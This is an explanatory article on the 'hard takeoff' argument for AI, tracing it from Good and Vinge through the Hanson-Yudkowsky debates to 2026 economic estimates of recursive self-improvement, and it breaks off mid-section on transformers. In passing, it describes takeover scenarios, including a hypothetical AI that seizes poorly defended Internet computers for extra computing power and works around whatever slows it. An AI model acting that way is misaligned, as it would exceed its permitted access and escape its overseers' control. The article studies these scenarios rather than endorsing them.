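# The hard takeoff argument for AI, and the claim that human intelligence was itself a discontinuity

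## What is a hard takeoff, and where did the argument come from?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, too fast for people to react. *Takeoff* means this transition at any speed, and a *soft takeoff* is one that takes years or decades. "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.

The best-known case for a hard takeoff comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, who set it out in his blog post "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December 2008. Much of his case rests on *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves the methods by which it thinks, the improved AI is better at finding improvements, and so on. He also argued that human intelligence had already broken sharply with everything before it, even though early humans couldn't redesign their own brains. Researchers can check this claim against fossils,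 genes and stone tools, but even if it is true, it may not be relevant to machines.

### Fast, discontinuous, local

Definitions of a hard takeoff vary. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, said it would take perhaps less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors". *AI Takeoff*, on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate has taken place, allows anything from minutes to months, but adds that the increase in capability is abrupt and local as well as fast. Speed, abruptness and locality are different properties, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

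The speed of a takeoff is how much an AI improves in a given amount of time, and fast improvement can still be predictable. If an AI's score on some measure doubles every month for a year, it ends up about four thousand times higher, which is fast. But the scores form a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so someone who had plotted the first three months could have predicted the rest by extending the line.

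A discontinuity is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend. The term makes sense only for a stated measure and time scale. A discontinuity can be slow enough to give people years to respond. For example, an ability might improve by 1% a year for two centuries and then double over the next ten years. That breaks the trend, because doubling at the old rate would have taken about seventy years, but people would still have a decade to respond.

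In a *local takeoff*, one project or one AI outgrows all the others combined. If a laboratory publishes a method that makes every system ten times more capable, and its rivals copy it within a month, the jump is large but not local, because no project has pulled ahead.

Not all the early writers who expected a fast takeoff thought a single machine would win. When Vinge listed the futures he would bet on in 1998, the top of his list was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning superhuman intelligence that emerges across many small connected systems. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent, also expected very fast growth, but spread across the economy. Yudkowsky himself saw the distinction. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a comment in which he complained that Hanson's post about how far one competitor might outrun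 the rest should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

### From Good to Vinge

The self-improvement half of the argument is older than the word "takeoff". Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he guessed that the first one would use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Vinge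 (1993) quoted his definition and argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

The weight here falls on the step from "could design better machines" to "explosion", and Good gives no rate for it. A machine that needed ten years to design a successor 1% better than itself would satisfy his premise, and nobody would call the result an explosion. Filling that gap is most of what later writers tried to do. (Good had predecessors, and had used the word "explosion" himself in 1959. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea through John von Neumann's lectures of 1949 and a talk of Turing's from 1951, in which Turing expected that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers".)

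Vinge added human origins to the argument. In a paper for a March 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, and compared the coming change to "the rise of human life on Earth". He reasoned that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would create a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge wrote that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event, or a day or two, and the one he named was the rise of humankind.

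Vinge's analogy depends very little on the fossil record. It compares the rates at which animals and humans solve problems, and it would hold even if our ancestors had taken five million years to get from one rate to the other. Yudkowsky's later version depends more on the fossil record, because he used human intelligence as an example of a sharp break.

### The argument in 1998, and the first use of the phrase

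The 2008 blog debate was largely a second round of a discussion Hanson had organized in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). An open discussion followed that September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. One commentator, the philosopher Max More, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastic superintelligence.

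Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. His reply concerned a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite its own code, and he described its progress with three quantities. Power is the computing hardware it has, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of that power, and intelligence lets it improve its efficiency. The AI stalls if a gain in intelligence barely improves efficiency, but the process sustains itself if the improvement is enough to produce the next gain. The 2008 equations are a later form of the same idea. He expected the program to get stuck early, when it could tune its existing parts but not design new ones, and then to undergo "a sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human level and rapidly pass it. He was tentative about some of this, and conceded several times that More could be right.

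In 1998, Yudkowsky refused to draw conclusions about AI from the human case. All humans have much the same level of intelligence, which could support More's doubt because it might mark a ceiling for any mind. Yudkowsky answered that evolution wired the brain and the brain does not rewire itself, so "You can't draw conclusions from one system to the other." Hanson then asked where Yudkowsky's conclusions came from, if not from analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that they came from the design, and that it was "not a time for analogic reasoning". *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson, 1998) preserves the exchange. By 2008, Yudkowsky was using human evolution as one of the supports for his own argument. The two positions can be reconciled, since the brain might set no ceiling for machines and its history might still be informative. But his use of the human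 case did change, and an objector could quote his earlier statements against his later ones.

Hanson had also made his counter-argument by then. In the surviving posts from the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he contrasts Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress as "a few big wins" with his own view that progress takes many small insights, which people need years to accumulate.

The earliest use of "hard takeoff" that turns up is in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998), a message Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September 1998 as part of the same discussion. It sorts the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, without defining any of them. People usually define a new term, so the phrase may already have been in circulation. The word "takeoff" certainly was, since four days earlier Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*,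 had written of a "relatively long takeoff time" for the enhancement of human intelligence. But the vocabulary had not settled, and on 17 September Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, was contrasting a "Strong" with a "Soft" Singularity. Who coined "hard takeoff" probably cannot be firmly established, because the list began in 1991 and Muehlhauser reports that its subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private, though a reader of his found that posts from 1996 and 1997 survive.

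### The debate of November and December 2008

By 2008 Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky worked at the organisation that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson had suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against historical growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, who by his own account had never thought of his view as something that could produce numbers. He held that trends are a poor guide when the causes behind them change, and that one can then only reason about the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions.

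Hanson opened the exchange on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool. Its staff improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the tools again, keep the results to themselves, and plan to stop only when they can burst out and "take over the world". He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The next day he offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had seen by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that pursued this plan for years. The team showed video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced almost nobody. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as the few key ones. On 15 November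 he asked why, if the UberTool story is implausible, the same story is plausible with an AI in place of the company.

On 18 November Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. These estimates are for a takeoff that is fast, discontinuous and local all at once, so someone who gives a low estimate may still expect fast progress. In the comments Yudkowsky said he was hardly the inventor of the hard-takeoff idea, and credited Good. Hanson replied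 that earlier versions were "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of growth economics, and asked for the best presentation available so that he could criticise it.

Yudkowsky's posts over the following two weeks amount to an answer. He began on 19 November with the origin of life and went on to brains (23 November), how one improvement leads to another (24 and 25 November), and why he thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak (26 November). A post on recursive self-improvement came next, and then "Hard Takeoff", which is hard to follow alone because it draws on all of them. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, contributed two guest posts about brain emulation (copying a particular human brain into software), which Hanson thought more likely to come first than AI written by hand. James Miller, an economist, contributed one guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots". The main exchange continued into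 December without either man persuading the other.

They argued it again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to LessWrong. The 2013 book collects the posts, including "Hard Takeoff" as chapter 35 of 62, with a selection of comments, a transcript of the debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to strengthen the argument.

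### The human lineage in outline

Yudkowsky's appeal to human origins relies on the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly six to seven million years ago, though estimates range from about five million to ten million. Members of the human line since that split are called *hominins* (texts from 2008 often call them "hominids"). The main groups overlap in time, and the family tree has many branches rather than a single line of descent.

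| Group | Approximate dates | Relation to living people |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins, such as *Sahelanthropus* and *Ardipithecus* | 7 to 4.4 million years ago | Near the split; specialists dispute which belong on the human side |
| Australopiths, including the skeleton "Lucy" | 4.2 to 2 million years ago, with some relatives surviving later | Upright walkers; one of their populations probably gave rise to *Homo* |
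| Early *Homo* and *Homo erectus* | From 2.8 million years ago; *H. erectus* from about 2 million to 100,000 years ago | Probably include direct ancestors |
| Neanderthals and Denisovans | From about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | A sister branch that interbred with *Homo sapiens* |
| *Homo sapiens* | From about 300,000 years ago | All living people |

Humans and chimpanzees share a last common ancestor that was neither human nor chimpanzee. Both lines have been evolving since they split, so the difference between living humans and living chimpanzees built up over a combined total of some thirteen million years. Comparing the two species today shows how large the gap is, but not how quickly it opened or in what order its parts appeared, because every population in between has died out.

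## Why would self-improving AI either stall or explode?

"Hard Takeoff" compares self-improving AI with two earlier kinds of improvement. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains, and Yudkowsky thought this progress had been roughly steady or had sped up somewhat. Human brains then improved a stock of knowledge, which grew much faster, perhaps exponentially or faster still. The improver stayed roughly constant in both cases, because better brains didn't increase the pressure of natural selection and better knowledge didn't change the brain's design. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would be improving the improver itself, so the process would become a loop.

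He explained the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, so the total gain is y = mt, where m is the yearly gain and t is the number of years. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of gain is proportional to the amount already built up. The equation is then dy/dt = my, and its solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). At 5% for fifty years, a $100 bond brings in $250 if the investor spends the interest, whereas reinvesting it continuously turns the $100 into about $1,218.

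Reinvesting a bond's interest produces exponential growth, which neither stalls nor explodes, since the percentage increase is the same every year. Yudkowsky went further and argued that when a complicated process starts to feed on its own output, it should either peter out quickly, because improvements fail to produce more improvements, or go "FOOM". He thought a soft takeoff would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns". His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chips had improved exponentially while humans did the research, and he thought it would be odd to get the same curve once the improving computers did the research.

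Yudkowsky dismissed as a fairy tale the objection that an AI would make the easy improvements first and find the rest harder. For this to produce a smooth takeoff, he said, returns would have to diminish by the right amount at every stage, including each move to new hardware. He also asked why the easy improvements should run out near human level and not far above it. He accepted that physics sets limits, but thought they were probably so far above the human brain that they wouldn't affect his prediction.

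He expected one jump in particular, when an AI understands AI theory as well as human researchers do. It would need to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, and not just its own code. He guessed that this ability would appear at about the same time as roughly human-level general ability, though he admitted he didn't trust the guess much.

### Is there really nothing in between?

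A simple family of equations is enough to test the "exactly right" claim. Let y be an AI's ability relative to where it starts, so y = 1 at the beginning, and let t be time in years. Suppose that

dy/dt = y^p

where p describes the returns. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If p is below 1, it improves less than twice as fast, and if p is above 1, more than twice as fast.

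| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | y = (1 + t/2)^2 | y = e^t | y = (1 − t/2)^−2 |
| Ability at year 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Ability at year 1.8 | 3.6 | 6 | 100 |
| Ability at year 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | none (infinite at year 2) |
| Time to the first doubling | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| Each later doubling | takes 41% longer than the last | takes the same time | takes 29% less time than the last |

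With p = 0.5, there are strong diminishing returns, and growth slows from 100% a year at the start to about 17% a year by year 10. But it never stops. Ability is 36 times its starting level after ten years and about 2,600 times after a hundred. If ability near the human level rose like this, most people would call it a soft takeoff.

A real stall needs something like a ceiling, or a chain in which each improvement leads to a smaller one. If each gain allows another half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Yudkowsky seems to have had this kind of chain in mind when he wrote about petering out, but it is only one of many ways returns can diminish.

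There's no gap around p = 1 either. With p = 0.9, ability reaches 1,024 at year 10 and is still growing at 50% a year. With p = 1.1, it becomes infinite at year 10. But after one year, the AI with p = 0.9 has reached 2.6 and the AI with p = 1.1 has reached 2.9, so an observer could easily mistake one curve for the other. In this family, exactly exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which economists call a "knife-edge", but a soft takeoff doesn't have to be exactly exponential.

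Whether to expect a hard takeoff depends on the time scale as well as on p. The fuller equation is dy/dt = m × y^p, where m sets the time scale, and the table uses m = 1 per year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes 18 years with p = 0.5 and 1.8 years with p = 1.5. If m is 0.05 per year, even the curve with p = 1.5 takes 40 years to become infinite. If m is 100 per year, the curve with p = 0.5 gives a hundredfold gain in about nine weeks, despite its diminishing returns.

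### The uranium pile

Yudkowsky separated these two questions himself a few years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), using the example of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team started it at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

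The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

If k had been 0.9994, 1,000 neutrons would have dwindled to two or three after 10,000 generations, ignoring any neutrons from outside. With k at 1.0006, they would have grown to about 400,000. A difference of about a tenth of a percent in k determines whether the reaction dies out or sustains itself.

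But the speed of growth also depends on how long a generation takes, which k doesn't measure. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons were "delayed", meaning they came from the later breakdown of fission products. Without them k would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction couldn't grow faster than the delayed neutrons arrived. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling at that k takes about 1,155 generations with or without delayed neutrons, but the generations are about 1,200 times shorter without them.

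An AI's self-improvement stalls unless each improvement leads to at least one more of the same size, and its speed depends on how long each round takes. An AI that improves itself by designing better chips has to wait for someone to manufacture them, which could take years. An AI that changes the software tools around it might finish a round in hours. Yudkowsky's explosive scenario involves the second kind of AI, which can use its gains to improve itself further without waiting for new chip factories. He said he wasn't arguing by analogy, and noted that an explosion is more likely with AI in one respect, because an AI might look for a way round whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium doesn't look for a way round the control rod. He also conceded that nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate k for an AI, as Fermi could for his pile.

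In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that ability can't become infinite in a finite time if rounds have a minimum length, however large the gains. Only finitely many rounds fit into the time, and each adds a finite amount. In the p = 1.5 case, an AI that improves once a year instead of continuously has an ability of only 4.8 at year 2, when the continuous curve becomes infinite. At year 6 its ability is about 21,000.

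Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that doubles their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make rounds arbitrarily short, so he treats growth that is faster than exponential, but never infinite, as the normal outcome of a strong feedback loop. Such growth would still be almost as dangerous, as the figure of 21,000 suggests.

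### Why should the time scale be ours?

Readers of the 2008 post made both of these points less formally. One later commenter on LessWrong called the choice between stalling and exploding a false dichotomy. The commenter argued that m in dy/dt = my can take any value, with no line separating fast from slow, and suggested estimating m. This criticism is right about the equation in the post.

Phil Goetz, commenting as Phil_Goetz6, objected to the time scale. Yudkowsky had written that real AI progress would have too many jumps and bottlenecks for mathematics to predict its course. Goetz replied that Yudkowsky therefore had no basis for saying that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Goetz also thought the argument worked only if no part of the process had negative feedback. Research in a single field tends to need exponentially more resources for constant progress, he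 said, and an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would be working in a single field. He was willing to accept that a hard takeoff was probable, but wanted equations with specific numbers before accepting that it was almost inevitable.

Yudkowsky answered that you can know an asteroid must pass through a small gap in space to hit the Earth without being able to predict its exact path. He thought the human time scale of months to decades was a similarly small gap in the huge range of speeds at which processes can run. It seems large to us because we live in it. A self-improving AI would therefore probably improve either so slowly that it looked stuck or so fast that it looked like an explosion.

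This argument is better than the one about an exactly right law, because it concerns m rather than the shape of the curve. It would be quite strong if we knew nothing about the speed of AI research, but Goetz answered that AI starts on the human time scale. People do the early work of improving it, possibly for many years, and after that it still depends on the human economy for parts. So we can observe the starting speed, which isn't a random draw from all possible speeds. Goetz added that if the explosion can't begin until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people might get years or decades of warning.

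Progress that starts at a human pace can still speed up later. The roboticist Hans Moravec had modelled the shift from human to computer research in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In his model, computer speed grows exponentially as long as people do all the research at a steady pace. He then added a contribution from computers, proportional to their speed. This contribution hardly matters at first, so growth still looks exponential, but it later dominates and the modelled speed becomes infinite at a definite date.

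In Moravec's equations, computer speed becomes infinite exactly one of the old doubling times after computers begin to contribute as much as people. If speed doubled every two years under human research, this last stage would take two years, which is short but not a matter of hours. The equations also leave out the fact that ideas get harder to find and that each round takes some minimum time, both of which would make the stage longer.

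### Measuring the returns to research

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper was partly a response to requests like Goetz's. It is about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in and say which historical observations would refute it. He then described three possibilities.

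In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For example, returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work put in, so a thousand units of work would buy 6.908 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would raise the figure only to 6.915. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky's evidence for this case included the evolution of the human brain and the compound growth that people have achieved through farming, science and computers without being able to upgrade their brains. The three cases clarify the disagreement, but they don't include a measured value of k for AI.

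Economists have a way of getting closer to one. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces technology, and Ord explains how recent work applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate of technology falls over time.

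Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI can do research as well as people can. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. L therefore rises in proportion to A, and A's percentage growth rate increases over time if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency makes that rate about 15% higher. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, each doubling makes it about 13% lower. Researchers can try to estimate λ and β from history.

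*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research effort. It reports a similar finding for software from a 2025 paper on a possible "software intelligence explosion", which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published with the research group Forethought. They found that past software progress wouldn't have been self-sustaining without some further feedback loop. AI that does research would be such a loop. Eth and Davidson also considered AI that makes each round of training shorter than the last, but they expected training time to reach a minimum eventually. A companion paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden examines how quick and how big a software intelligence explosion would be.

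Cunningham and colleagues then tried to work out whether the loop is now strong enough for AI progress to accelerate even with no more human researchers or computing power. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI gets more research done, and more research produces better algorithms. Their test multiplies three numbers, and a product above 1 means that progress would accelerate.

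The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, which suggests a return of about 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many tests. Data from past models suggests that one more point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency. There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining number, which is how much an extra point increases research effort. But the other two numbers imply that it would have to be about 15% for self-improvement to sustain itself.

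For a rough comparison, the economists used two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was hard to distinguish from zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the required 15%. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

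Neither the 9% nor the 15% can bear much weight. The required figure moves a great deal with the assumed speed of algorithmic progress.

 

Published estimates of that speed, which Cunningham and colleagues collect, run from 1.5 times to 10 times a year. They don't all measure the same thing, since some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. Putting each into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives these requirements:

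| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (first stage of training, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (first stage, largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 13% |
| 10 times (whole process) | 7% |

The loop already sustains itself under the highest estimate, where 9% is enough, but is far from doing so under the lowest. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17% a point, above the required 15%. But if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the requirement is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

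In a 2026 research note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They said they were least certain about the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A result below the requirement would mean that AI progress couldn't keep accelerating on its own, but not that it would stall. Laboratories are still adding researchers and computers, and progress can stay very fast while they do.

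The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, provides some direct evidence on that uncertain link. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models the same task, with up to $10,000 each, starting from an already highly optimised record. The Decoder reported that the AI agents had made only small contributions so far. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents find some improvements cheaply, but their progress levels off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than that of people. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low ones. This evidence covers only one task, and the agents' curve comes from a single run. Better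 agents might also make more progress before levelling off.

The loop could also accelerate for a while and then stop. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, even making that step free would only halve the total cost. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A contributor to *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that a program running at 25% of its possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. But other parts of AI research have had much more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700.

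Computing power might set a firmer limit. There is evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, if the supply of chips stopped growing, AI ability would level off completely, however good the AI researchers were. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on small runs.

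## What else could make AI progress jump, apart from self-improvement?

Yudkowsky thought self-improvement was the most important reason to expect a hard takeoff, but he gave several others. "Cascades, Cycles, Insight" (24 November 2008) and "Recursion, Magic" (25 November 2008) list the five sources of sudden gain named in their titles. Cycles are regular loops like the one in the uranium pile, and "magic" was his word for methods that nobody has thought of yet. "Hard Takeoff" added several sources that concern computing power, and the possibility that ability rises steeply near the human level, as the gap between humans and chimpanzees might suggest.

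A week later, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) called his main supports "to some extent disjunctive", meaning that a hard takeoff could happen even if only one held. He borrowed an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A prosecutor who offers the jury three motives for a murder sounds less certain than a prosecutor who offers one, but it's more likely that at least one of the three is right.

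### Cascades and insights

A cascade is a series of different improvements, each of which makes the next possible. Yudkowsky's historical example was farming. He doubted that a hundred times as many people would produce a hundred times as much useful thought. But settled farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. Food surpluses and cities also let some people spend their whole lives on one subject.

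Nobody's brain had to change for this to happen, so a cascade doesn't need self-improvement. But each step must bring another big step within easy reach, and Yudkowsky admitted that it's very hard to predict where this will happen. Hanson replied that writing was an implausible main cause of the roughly hundredfold rise in growth rates that came with farming, and he thought specialisation was a better candidate. Thousands of years passed between the first farms and the first writing, so even a large cascade can be slow.

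An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them survive. A person who understands addition can handle all of these cases with that one piece of knowledge.

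AI programmers with a comparable insight into intelligence might suddenly move far ahead of everyone else, without any help from the AI. This could happen only if such an insight exists and remains undiscovered until AI is otherwise quite advanced. Hanson agreed that insights vary in scope, but thought there were probably many narrow ones and only a few wide ones.

### More hardware, faster hardware, bigger minds

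"Hard Takeoff" describes an AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified. It then gains more computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the Internet or renting a bigger cluster. Yudkowsky supposed that if the AI's methods were fairly inefficient, 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast.

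On those figures the fifty years become five, a big gain but not a hard takeoff. To finish in a week, the AI would have to work 2,600 times as fast. If every tenfold speedup takes another 10,000-fold increase in hardware, that would require about 46 trillion times its original hardware. If speed rose in proportion to hardware, 2,600 times the hardware would be enough. So the jump depends on how well the AI's software uses extra hardware. Yudkowsky's other answer was that the extra power might let each improvement lead to more than one further improvement, but that relies on self-improvement.

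He also argued from the speed of chips. A neuron fires about 100 times a second at best, whereas a processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, which is 20 million times as fast. If one cycle could do the work of one neural step, a year of human thought would take less than two seconds. Even if each neural step took 10,000 cycles, a year of thought would take about four and a half hours.

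This works only if thinking can be done as a long series of quick steps. Yudkowsky suspected that it can, and that the brain does so much in parallel mainly to make up for its slowness. If he was right, a good enough program running on existing computers could suddenly think much faster than people. He called this kind of unused potential an overhang, and mentioned another kind in experimental data that people have gathered but not used efficiently. Language models don't fit this picture very well, because they do an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel for each word, so they think much more slowly than a chip's clock speed suggests.

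He also argued that one large mind can do more than many small ones. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. A thousand scientists have to share their ideas in words, whereas a single mind that had read all their papers could connect the ideas in them directly. An AI that spread onto more hardware might therefore gain much more than a society does from a larger population.

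The chimpanzee comparison doesn't isolate size, though. Yudkowsky himself thought changes in the brain's design almost certainly mattered far more than its size. One reader objected that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as large as ours. A fairer test of size would compare one large AI with many small ones of the same design, using the same total hardware.

### Do these reasons overlap?

Suppose a hard takeoff has five possible causes, each with a 20% chance of being real. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 67%. Suppose instead that all five depend on the same premise, which has a 25% chance of being true, and that each has an 80% chance of being real if the premise holds. Each cause still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is real falls to 25%.

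*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011), a LessWrong post, makes this objection with the example of Mary, who will go to the supermarket if she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine. A visit sounds likely, but she also needs money, and the supermarket has to be open. We might not even know whether Mary is a person or a dog. One reader replied that any prediction can be written as a list of alternatives or a list of requirements. That's true, so the form of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show much about how likely its conclusion is, and one has to look for premises that the alternatives share.

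The six reasons on this list probably amount to two or three distinct ones. Extra hardware, faster chips and a larger mind all help only if the software can turn more computing power into much more ability. An insight might provide that software, in which case the insight and the overhang of spare hardware are parts of one event. The claim that ability rises steeply near human level is also about how much ability a small change can produce. Cascades are more separate, since they could happen without any spare hardware.

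### Architecture, content or hardware?

After the live debate, Hanson (2011) argued in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the disagreement came down to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture here means the general design of thinking, as opposed to knowledge of particular topics. He thought that superintelligent machines would exist, but that their abilities would come mainly from accumulated knowledge and computing power, and only a little from architecture.

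Hanson's evidence was that most of the value of innovation across the economy comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers also told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. And he thought recent successes, such as IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, owed more to cheaper hardware and to combining many small contributions.

He excluded the general advantages of computers over brains, because every team building AI would have them. This is a good reason to doubt that they would produce a *local* takeoff, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump that all the teams share.

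Yudkowsky and Hanson both appealed to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko could change its own rules of thumb, including its rules for inventing rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before, but later stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, while Lenat concluded that it lacked knowledge. Lenat's theory was that a system can learn faster the more knowledge it has, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge store of hand-entered facts. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible, although he conceded in 2011 that Cyc still didn't learn fast.

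The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which became the basis of modern language models, is a better test. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, to measure how much less computing power a transformer needs to predict text as well as an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time.

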